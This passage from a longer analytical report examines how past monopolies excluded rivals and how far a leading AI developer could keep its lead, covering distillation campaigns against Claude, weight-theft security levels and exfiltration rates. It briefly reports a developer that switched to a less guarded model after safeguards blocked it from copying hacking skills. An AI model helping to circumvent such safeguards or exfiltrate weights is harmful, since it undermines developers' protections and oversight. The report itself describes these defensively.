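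Many entrants broke the rules. Carl Laemmle, a distributor who turned to making films, kept working while he fought hundreds of lawsuits from the pool. Independents bought film stock abroad until Kodak began selling to them in 1911. An alliance of independents distributed almost 2,200 films between May 1910 and June 1912. That was about as many per year as General Film averaged over its life, though General Film must have released more at its peak. The independents also did well with longer films, while several members of the pool stuck to short ones.

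The Justice Department sued in 1912, a court ruled against the pool in 1915, and in 1917 the Supreme Court held that the owner of a projector patent couldn't dictate which films a cinema showed. By then the pool had lost control of the market.

Xerox had a stronger position because it owned its patents alone. It introduced the first successful plain-paper office copier in 1959, when the original patent on the copying process was about to expire, and protected the machine with many newer patents. The Federal Trade Commission put Xerox's share of plain-paper copiers in the early 1970s at about 95%. But the Japanese firm Canon had already developed a different process that avoided Xerox's patents, and it began selling a copier in 1970. IBM entered the market the same year.

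In 1975 Xerox settled with the Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to license its patents cheaply. Over the next few years it lost about half its share of the American market, mostly to Japanese firms that sold small, inexpensive machines. The settlement made entry easier, but Canon's head start suggests that Xerox would have lost some of its position anyway.

### Refusing to connect

Telephones have a network effect, meaning each one is worth more when more people have one. Suppose a telephone is worth *q* + *bn* to its owner, where *q* is the quality of the service, *n* is the number of people it can reach and *b* is the value of reaching each one. If the leader has *N* subscribers and refuses to connect a new company's customers to them, the new company has to offer an advantage in quality or price worth more than *bN* to win its first customer, whereas any advantage would be enough if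 the leader had to connect them.

The Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), first used patents to keep out competitors. Its main competitor, Western Union, left the telephone business in 1879 in return for a share of Bell's rental income. When the basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered, and by 1907 they had nearly half of the country's telephones. Bell refused to connect most of its direct competitors to its long-distance lines, and it bought many of these companies. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, it promised to open its long-distance lines to independents and stop buying competitors without approval. Congress made such mergers easier again in 1921, and Bell resumed buying competitors.

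*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956 Bell owned or controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of telecommunications equipment. Bell's local companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so rivals had almost nobody to sell to.

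The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories for military research, lobbied to keep the group together. Under the consent decree that settled the case in 1956, Bell kept Western Electric but had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. A government agency that needs a monopolist may therefore protect it from other agencies, which could easily happen with AI.

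Bell's control weakened when regulators began to require it to let others connect to its network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that customers could attach other companies' equipment. A year later it let MCI, a new company, carry calls between Chicago and St Louis by microwave radio, which avoided the cost of laying cable. MCI still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers, and the two fought over access for years. The government sued again in 1974. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local companies, and did so on 1 January 1984.

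### Exclusive contracts and buying rivals

The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) lost its last important patent protection in 1909 but remained the only American producer of new aluminium for three more decades. Power companies had signed contracts with Alcoa promising not to supply other aluminium makers, and foreign producers had agreed with it to divide up markets. A consent decree banned both practices in 1912. That year a French group began building a smelter in North Carolina, but it ran short of money when war broke out, and Alcoa bought the site.

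Alcoa, which then supplied more than 90% of the new aluminium sold in the United States, also built plants before there was demand for their output. Judge Learned Hand, ruling against the company in 1945, wrote that it met newcomers with "new capacity already geared into a great organization". Alcoa had gone three decades without patent protection before the Second World War brought in competitors. Reynolds Metals started smelting in 1941 with a government loan. The government also built its own aluminium plants for aircraft production, and after the war it transferred most of them to Reynolds and another entrant, Kaiser. By 1950 Alcoa had only about half of American capacity, although no court had broken it up.

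Google, by contrast, won its market with a better product. It handled about 80% of American searches in 2009 and close to 90% by 2020. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had kept this position illegally by paying phone makers, carriers and browser companies to make Google their default search engine. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) puts the payment to Apple alone at about $20 billion in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court considered the contracts exclusive in practice even where they didn't formally require exclusivity.

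An entrant finds it hard to outbid Google to be the default search engine because it earns less from each search. It has fewer advertisers, and fewer users whose clicks it can learn from. Without being the default, it struggles to attract more advertisers or users.

Google also bought more than 260 companies between 2001 and 2020, according to a congressional count that Vaheesan cites. One was Android, whose phones then became an outlet for Google search. A leader can profit from buying its rivals because competition lowers prices. Suppose a monopolist would earn a total profit of 100, while two competitors would earn 30 each. The entrant should accept any offer above 30, and the leader gains from buying it at any price below 70. But if a new entrant appears after every purchase and each sells for about 30, two takeovers leave the leader with 40 and three leave it with 10, which is less than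 the 30 it would have earned by competing. Takeovers therefore work best when few people know how to enter the market.

Acquisitions fail to shut out an entrant that won't sell or grows too quickly. Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission sued to undo both deals, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta no longer had a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance built.

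### What has happened to Google since the ruling

In September 2025 Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban would hurt the companies it pays. New competition from generative AI was a key factor in the decision, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025).

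According to the Department of Justice, the ruling bars Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, its AI chatbot. Google must also give competitors some data from its search index and some data on its users' behaviour, but not advertising data (Fortune, 2025). These obligations last six years.

The remedies in the Google search case have been slow to take effect. In May 2026, Judge Mehta refused Google's request to pause data sharing during its appeal because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court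 To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December.

In a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state governments argue that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google will stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". In September 2026 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising business, which she had earlier found to be an illegal monopoly. American enforcers have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. A dominant AI company could therefore expect years of litigation before a court did anything drastic, and it might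 need only a few years to secure its position.

### How long the monopolies lasted

The dates below are approximate, since companies rarely gain or lose a market on a single day. Bell appears twice because it lost its first monopoly before building the second.

| Monopoly | Peak position in the United States | Period | Years | Main causes of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, patents | Almost all telephones | 1879–1894 | 15 | Patents expired |
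| Motion Picture Patents Company | All the major film producers | 1908–1915 | 7 | Independents, then the courts |
| Alcoa | Over 90% of new aluminium | 1893–1941 | 48 | Government loans and wartime plants |
| Bell, network | 98% of long-distance and 85% of local facilities | 1921–1984 | 63 | Microwave radio, forced connection, break-up |
| Xerox | About 95% of plain-paper copiers | 1960–1975 | 15 | Rival processes, forced licensing, Japanese entrants |
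| Google search | About 90% of searches | 2009–present | 17 so far | None yet |

The median is about 16 years, but the typical attempt to shut out rivals must be shorter, since these monopolies are famous because they lasted. A company that shut out its rivals for six months and then lost the market would hardly appear in a history book. The American government brought an antitrust case against every company in the table, so the table makes state action look like a more common cause of decline than it probably is. It also leaves out monopolies that nobody challenged, some of which may have lasted longer.

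Most of these monopolies depended on a single country's laws. American patents protected Xerox from imitators selling in America, but they couldn't stop Canon from doing research in Tokyo. Alcoa was the only company making aluminium in the United States, but several European companies made it too. The competitors that eventually emerged usually came from abroad, used a new technology or had help from the state. The Phoebus cartel also faced competition from Japanese workshops.

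The film independents don't fit this pattern well. Laemmle and Fox were insiders who had distributed the pool's own films. They used much the same equipment as the pool and were taking business from it before any court helped them. The telephone companies that entered after 1894 were also American and used Bell's basic invention, and the state helped them only by letting the patents lapse on time. A monopolist therefore can't assume that sealing a border will keep entrants out.

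Google is a harder exception because its position crosses borders. It handles around 90% of searches worldwide, under many legal systems, without any patent that keeps rivals out. It is weak mainly in places such as China, Russia and South Korea, which all have strong local search engines. In China, government censorship and blocking also kept Google out. A good product with valuable default placements can therefore spread much further than a legal privilege, but a state that wants its own supplier can still resist it.

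### How much exclusion slows rivals down

Market share measures whether a monopolist kept its customers, but a project trying to dominate a technology must also measure how much it slows its rivals' research. Economists have estimated this effect from changes in patenting when exclusion began or ended.

Petra Moser and Ryan Lampe studied the first American patent pool, which sewing-machine makers ran from 1856 to 1877. In theory, a pool should encourage innovation in its own technology by ending lawsuits among its members. *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2011) found signs of the opposite in patents and in new firms' inventions. One industry can't settle the matter, so they later examined 20 industries that formed pools in the 1930s, when the New Deal government tolerated them, and compared technologies that the pools covered with related ones that they didn't.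 Written Description (2012), a patent-law blog, reports the result as a 16% fall in patenting after a pool formed. Members of the sewing-machine pool slowed down the most, so a project that uses a pool to stay ahead may slow its own innovation.

The Bell decree of 1956 provides a test of the opposite case, free licensing. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents of the same year and technical class that had been cited equally often. Other companies cited the two groups at similar rates until 1954, then began citing Bell's patents more once free licensing was in prospect. Over the first five years, the increase was 17% overall, 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6% among large, old companies.

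None of that increase came in telecommunications equipment, the industry the government was trying to open. A rival could now use Bell's inventions for free, but it still couldn't connect its telephones to Bell's network. Removing one barrier does little if another still keeps entrants from the same customers. Outside telecommunications, the licences helped to spread the transistor and start the American semiconductor industry.

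Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied what happened when the United States confiscated German chemical patents during the First World War and licensed them to American firms. German companies had received 70% of American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. Moser and Voena divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which received at least one licence, and counted patents by American inventors in each. After the war, the fields with licences gained about 0.15 more patents a year than the others, an increase of nearly 25%, or about 20% in other versions of the test. The same comparison found no effect for French inventors, who couldn't use the licences.

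The full benefit took eight or nine years to arrive because a patent rarely contains everything a competitor needs. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated German patents and failed. American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce BASF's process for making ammonia, because BASF had left critical details out of its patent application.

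Losing the patents didn't stop the Germans from inventing either. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser associate the American licences with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. One explanation is that new competition made German companies work harder.

These effects are modest if the aim is to make a lead permanent. If free access raises rivals' follow-on work by 17%, patents had been holding that work to about 85% of its level without them (1 ÷ 1.17). If a follower's whole research effort slowed by the same proportion, which is a very rough assumption, it would lose about 1.8 months a year, and a leader six months ahead would need more than three years to double its lead. Patent counts are a poor measure of research speed and miss inventions that companies keep secret, but the true effect would have to be several times larger to turn a short lead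 into dominance.

### Patents and connections in the AI market

Patents are probably weaker in AI than in any of these industries. Google has held an American patent on the basic design of the transformer since 2019, but its competitors still build their models on that design. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on a computer doesn't make it patentable, which made many software patents harder to defend. In April 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that applying standard machine-learning methods to a new kind of data isn't patentable either. The patent office has since become more open to patenting AI inventions, but courts can still invalidate the patents it grants.

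A valid patent on a training method would also be hard to enforce, because a developer can train its models where no competitor can see. Obtaining the patent can take two years, and at METR's latest estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take humans, doubles more than six times in that period. Big companies hold so many patents that any of them could countersue if sued for infringement.

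Leading developers can still refuse to connect or supply. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its models that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf lost some customers but carried on with other models. In the telephone example, *b* would be close to zero for a chatbot, because it answers one person's question just as well if nobody else uses it. This could change if people start relying on AI agents that deal mainly with other agents on the same platform, or on an assistant that has years of their records.

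Switching models is technically easy, because many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, and most large developers now support a common standard for linking models to other software. In practice, most customers stay with their supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, found in mid-2025 that only 11% of the business teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Yet the firm's estimates of business spending on access to models changed completely in two years.

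| Share of business spending | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| Sum of the three squared shares | 2,693 | 2,770 |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so there is reason for some doubt about the exact shares. The last row gives these three companies' contribution to the usual concentration index. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, and this market stayed well above that level while its leader lost nearly half its share. Measuring shares by released models instead gives an index of only about 490, because that count includes many developers that sell very little. A market can therefore have dozens of able producers, a few large sellers and no secure leader.

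Consumers are more loyal, but they also switch. According to the web-traffic firm Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbots fell from about 87% in January 2025 to 65% a year later, while Gemini's rose from about 6% to 21%. The sum of the two companies' squared shares fell from roughly 7,600 to 4,700. Google could promote Gemini through its own search engine and phones, which suggests that control of distribution matters more than having the first popular product. In January 2026 Apple said it would use Gemini models for a new version of its assistant, Siri. The court's ban on exclusive contracts for the Gemini app limits how far Google can use distribution to its advantage, as long as the judgment survives the appeal.

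### Investments and takeovers in AI

Cloud companies own large stakes in the AI developers that rent their computers. A Federal Trade Commission report of January 2025 found that these deals gave the investors shares of revenue and some influence over decisions, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The commission's staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to change supplier, and for start-ups to get computing power or hire workers. Control of the chips is a separate and probably stronger barrier.

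The ties between AI developers and the large technology companies that invest in them have so far become less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's new for-profit company but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI still promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and within a week it had also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Amazon and Google had already invested in Anthropic when Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to do so in November 2025. An investor with stakes in competing developers gains little by cutting off resources to one of them. But if these investors ever agreed on a joint plan, they could enforce it more easily than companies without such ties.

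Buying the main competitors would be extremely expensive. In February 2025 Elon Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI refused. By October, investors valued the company at $500 billion. Smaller rivals are easier to remove. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and to license its technology, without buying the company. Microsoft made a similar deal with the AI developer Inflection in 2024. Such deals can remove most of the threat a competitor poses while attracting less scrutiny than a full merger.

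High buyout prices also encourage others to enter, as in the example of the monopolist that buys three rivals in a row. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left senior posts at OpenAI and founded AI companies that each raised about $2 billion in 2025. A buyer would have to keep paying for companies like these, and it couldn't buy developers such as DeepSeek if the Chinese government opposed the sale.

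Commercial exclusion looks strong enough to keep small American firms from reaching customers, but too weak to stop a well-funded or foreign rival from building a comparable model. It would be failing if new developers kept releasing models only a few months behind the best ones, or if big customers routinely bought from several suppliers. Rivals would have more reason to worry if the leader stopped selling its best model to other companies and lost no customers as a result.

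## Keeping knowledge from reaching outsiders

A rival with money and customers still has to learn how to build the product. The firms in Mansfield's survey usually knew how a competitor's new product worked within about a year. Rivals can get this knowledge from several sources, and a rival that loses one can turn to another, so a project that wants to protect its lead has to restrict all of these sources.

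| Route | What would close it | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who leave | Bans on leaving, contracts against joining rivals, very high pay | Wages for idle people, and trouble recruiting |
| Publication | Delaying or stopping papers, keeping designs private | Fewer outside ideas, and the loss of researchers who want credit |
| Espionage | Vetting staff, isolating computers, telling people only what their jobs require | Slower work, because colleagues learn less from each other |
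| Suppliers | Making inputs in-house, or splitting orders so that no supplier sees everything | Higher costs and less specialist help |
| Examination of the product | Selling a service instead of the thing itself, or selling nothing | Lost revenue and feedback |
| Knowing that it can be done | Hiding the project's existence | No publicity, and few investors or allies |

Suppliers are an easily overlooked source of leaks, since a supplier that knows what data a developer is ordering can guess what the developer is trying to build. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. OpenAI and Google then moved work elsewhere for this reason.

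### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its skilled workers and machines at home. In the 1700s there were few reliable textbooks or journals, so bribing a skilled workman to leave his employer was the best way to steal an innovation, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. For decades the French government used John Holker, a Catholic Jacobite born near Manchester, to recruit English workmen and collect samples of English products and tools (ERIH, *On Early Technology Transfer*).

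Parliament outlawed the recruitment of artisans for foreign countries in 1719, and later banned the export of more tools and machines. An official notice in The Gazette lists the penalties. Recruiters faced a £500 fine and a year in prison for each artisan, then £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home lost his property in Britain and his right to inherit. Anyone who exported textile tools forfeited them and paid £200. A captain who knowingly carried them paid £100, as did a customs officer who knowingly let them through. Whoever sued for a fine kept half of it. By 1786 similar rules covered machines, models and plans for the cotton, iron and steel industries.

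Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789. He had been an apprentice in Derbyshire to a partner of Richard Arkwright, who opened the first water-powered cotton-spinning mill in 1771. Slater carried no drawings, but he built new machines from memory for Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant who had bought American copies of the English machines and couldn't get them to work. Slater's machines were spinning cotton by December 1790, nineteen years after Arkwright's mill opened.

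The power loom crossed the Atlantic faster. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, visited British mills between 1810 and 1812 and memorised what he saw. The ban on artisans emigrating didn't apply to him because he was a visitor. By 1814 he and the mechanic Paul Moody had a working loom in Massachusetts, when Britain had only a few thousand. The economist Rosenbloom records that the United States went from a minor producer of cotton textiles in 1800 to the second largest in the world by mid-century. American inventors also led the world in one branch of spinning machinery.

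It is hard to say how much of the nineteen years was due to Britain's laws. The historian David Jeremy finds in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that markets, technical limits and official efforts all affected when the Philadelphia region acquired British machines. In *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, he concludes that the technology spread mainly through migrant artisans and that the greatest barrier was secretiveness within the industry. Manufacturers who guarded their workshops may therefore have delayed rivals more than Parliament did.

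A parliamentary committee reported in 1824 that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the ban on their emigration, and that no new law was likely to stop a determined one. According to Hansard, the ban also unintentionally kept many artisans from returning, because they wrongly believed they had already broken the law by leaving. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843, though the Board of Trade licensed some exports. In Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the Manchester MP Mark Philips quotes machine makers who put the average premium for smuggling out a whole cotton mill at 25%. One exporter shipped 500 banned cutters for finishing cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, a farm tool. Another told the officials who refused him a licence that the machine would leave within 24 hours anyway.

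Philips was speaking for machine makers who wanted to sell abroad, but customs officers also thought the law impossible to enforce. William Gladstone explained why in an 1843 speech reported in Hansard. Britain had no general system of export duties, so officers didn't examine every parcel. Exporters sent machines out in pieces. When officers seized some, almost nobody else wanted them, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them. The list of banned machines also left out many of the newest and most valuable ones.

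In practice, Britain's ban on machinery exports raised foreign mills' costs only slightly. Some of its supporters had calculated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods. At that share, a 25% smuggling premium would have raised a foreign mill's costs by about 1.25%. The ban also helped to create competitors for British machine makers. Belgium's machine exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone admitted that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. In Zurich, manufacturers gave up making cotton machinery after Britain relaxed its rules.

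Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to show that Britain's controls on artisans leaving and machinery exports became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. After 1824, for example, artisans could leave with their skills, and merchants could export the machine tools for making spinning machines, but not always the spinning machines themselves. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, adds that know-how had moved from individual artisans to small teams and then into machine tools, and that officials were slow to adjust.

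### What spies took from the Manhattan Project

To keep the Manhattan Project secret, the US Army censored scientists' mail, fenced off whole towns and told most workers only what their jobs required. Soviet intelligence still had several sources inside the project.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist physicist who had fled to Britain. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*, he worked on uranium enrichment in New York from late 1943 and on the design of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos from August 1944, and he also gave the Soviets information about the hydrogen bomb. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, separately supplied parts of the plutonium design, which let Soviet scientists compare the accounts. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American one.

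The museum cites estimates that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) reports that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said spies had saved one or two years at most, because Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves. Flerov had a reason to play down the spies, as former Soviet intelligence officers had a reason to praise them, but his figure agrees with the others. The actual lag was four years and would have been about four and a half to six without spying, so espionage shortened it by 11% to 33%.

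Soviet scientists also learned much without spies. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took their silence as a sign of a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin about it. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 showed that a bomb could work, and within a week the American government published the Smyth Report, which described the main ways of making fissile material.

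Secrecy slowed the Americans down too. Richard Feynman, who supervised a group of young technicians doing calculations at Los Alamos, recalled that they solved three problems in nine months when they didn't know what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Some of that ninefold improvement came from better methods, so it overstates how much secrecy slowed them, but people clearly work faster when they are motivated and understand their work.

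The leak also took years to detect. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says that Fuchs confessed to having spied since 1942. The first clue to him came in 1949, when American codebreakers read an old cable from a Soviet office in New York, according to The New York Review of Books. By then the Soviet Union had just tested its bomb or was about to.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A customer can learn far more from an AI model than from an ordinary product, because the model will answer millions of questions. A developer can copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most American developers forbid competitors from distilling them.

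In February 2026, Google and OpenAI both described attempts to distil their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September the numbers were much larger, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

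| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Not every exchange was meant to train a new model, because Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Of the other two companies, SenseTime got some of its material by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax got some through its own resale service, which it ran through a shell company.

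People disagree about how much distillation helps the followers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and said it significantly shortens development, but they don't say by how many months. The dates in their account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out later in 2025, and R1 had already come out in January. Anthropic uses distillation to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. The number of exchanges indicates how much the followers wanted Claude's answers, but it doesn't measure how far behind they would be without them.

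Anthropic now looks for coordinated accounts, asks suspicious users to prove their identity and shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. The security agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers get. Under these measures, honest customers may face identity checks, lose access to the original reasoning or, if the developer mistakes them for distillers, get worse answers without knowing it.

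One developer's defences can also send followers to another developer. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Leading developers therefore have a reason to work together, since followers can still copy from the least protected comparable model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is the nearest they have come to acting as a cartel against outsiders. Sharing this information requires much less of them than a slowdown would, because each company gains from blocking copiers whatever the others do.

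### Stolen weights, departing staff and published research

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model itself rather than an imitation. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five security levels. The first stops amateurs, and the second stops professionals who aren't trying very hard. The third stops criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the fourth stops most operations by leading states. Only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and RAND thought nobody could reach that level without years of work and help from national security agencies. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they weren't meant to stop a state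 that specifically targeted the company.

A developer can protect a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to send out a terabyte. But the same connection could carry only about 25 page-long answers a second, so a developer with millions of customers would need a much higher limit. A model that only employees use is therefore easier to protect from theft over a network, though it is no easier to protect from theft by those employees.

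In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit Chinese firms. He started copying files in May 2022, and Google didn't find out until late 2023.

Most staff who leave take only their experience with them, and the law does little to stop them. California, where most leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers to stay out of the industry for up to a year. In 2025, Meta tried to catch up with the leading developers by making pay offers that, according to Sam Altman, included signing bonuses of $100 million. The leading project would have to match such offers for everyone who knew something important.

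Research papers are easier to control. Google published the design of the transformer in a 2017 paper. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months, about as long as the typical lead. But the leader can't stop followers from publishing. Several of the Chinese companies accused by Anthropic publish the weights of many of their models, so whatever one of them learns from Claude can reach every other developer.

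News that an approach works also helps outsiders. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model did better when it spent longer reasoning, but hid most of the reasoning. DeepSeek previewed a similar model about ten weeks later. The news probably helped DeepSeek decide what to try, but if the American agencies are right that DeepSeek was already distilling, it may have had more information than the news.

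### Keeping the product back

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic briefly withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, including Google, a competitor, so they could fix their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

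On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with extra safeguards. By September, the security agencies were reporting that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The restricted release had kept this class of model from the public for about two months, and Moonshot began learning from the public version within about three months of its release.

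A longer delay may be coming. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Their stated concern was safety rather than copying, but outsiders also can't distill a model that is kept internal. The news still got out through employees, so competitors know such models are possible.

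Holding back its best model costs a developer little only while its older model still beats what competitors sell. If the developer has a six-month lead, customers will have a reason to leave after about six months. The developer also loses revenue that would pay for the next model, and user reports of problems. In the simple model of feedback and diffusion, withholding lowers the feedback rate *a* as well as the diffusion rate *d*. If *a* falls from 0.3 to 0.2 a year and *d* from 0.5 to 0.3, the gap takes seven years to halve instead of three and a half. If *a* falls by as much as *d*, the gap closes just as fast as before, and the developer has still lost the revenue.

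In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman suggested that a project could sell what its technology produced and keep the technology to itself. A project with brain emulations could sell the books, music and games they made without revealing who made them, and spend the proceeds on research. An AI developer could likewise sell software or drug designs without letting outsiders use the model that produced them. It would have to compete in each of those industries, and buyers could still study the products, but they couldn't query the model. This would weaken Hanson's premise that a project couldn't resist selling the technology itself.

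### What a few months of secrecy are worth

Shulman also objected that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces keep them much longer when their people support the cause. Security worked badly against the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists sympathised with communism, but it worked better against Nazi Germany. Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees, not that secrets always leak.

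The two positions are compatible, and which matters more depends on the speed of progress. Keeping a secret for six months was worth little to a cotton manufacturer in 1790, but in AI the time horizon now doubles about 1.7 times in that period. If followers also speed up, however, they may need fewer months to work out the secret themselves, a possibility Kokotajlo found he had overlooked in his own argument.

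Faster progress makes it more valuable to guard people and plans, because those leaks don't speed up with the technology, but it does little to protect a model that anyone can buy. A researcher who has to wait a year before joining a competitor arrives with knowledge that is 3.3 doublings old at the present pace, and 6.7 doublings old if progress becomes twice as fast. Recruiting a spy takes about as long as it ever did. Distillation is much quicker. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

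Leaks through the product leave the earliest signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, or thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill. A competitor's model may also repeat the leader's peculiar mistakes, or improve suddenly without a matching increase in computing power. Theft and spying can go unnoticed for years, as in the cases of Fuchs and Ding. To detect them, the leader has to track how far behind the followers are. If the leader closes one route for leaks and the gap stays the same for a year, the route was unimportant or the followers have found another one.

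## Controlling an input that rivals need

A developer that knows how to build a competitor's model still needs chips to train it. Governments have often found it simpler to restrict inputs than ideas, because ore, factories and rockets are large and easy to count, while people can carry knowledge across a border in their memory. How well restricting an input works depends mostly on how soon the rival can find or build another source.

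### What makes an input a chokepoint

An input is a chokepoint if a few suppliers control most of it, buyers have no good substitute, and a new source takes a long time to build. Market share is the easiest of the three to measure, but it can be badly misleading on its own.

Suppose one supplier, or a group acting as one, sells a share *s* of the total, and many small outsiders sell the rest at the same price. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *e*% less and the outsiders produce *f*% more. The dominant supplier loses sales in both ways when it raises its price, so its most profitable markup, as a fraction of the price, is

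(price − cost) / price = *s* / (*e* + (1 − *s*)*f*),

where cost means the cost of making one more unit. If *e* is 1 and *f* is 2, a supplier with 90% of the market has a markup of 0.75, so it charges four times its cost. If its share falls to 60%, the markup falls to 0.33 and it can charge only one and a half times its cost. The table keeps *e* at 1 and varies how strongly outsiders respond.

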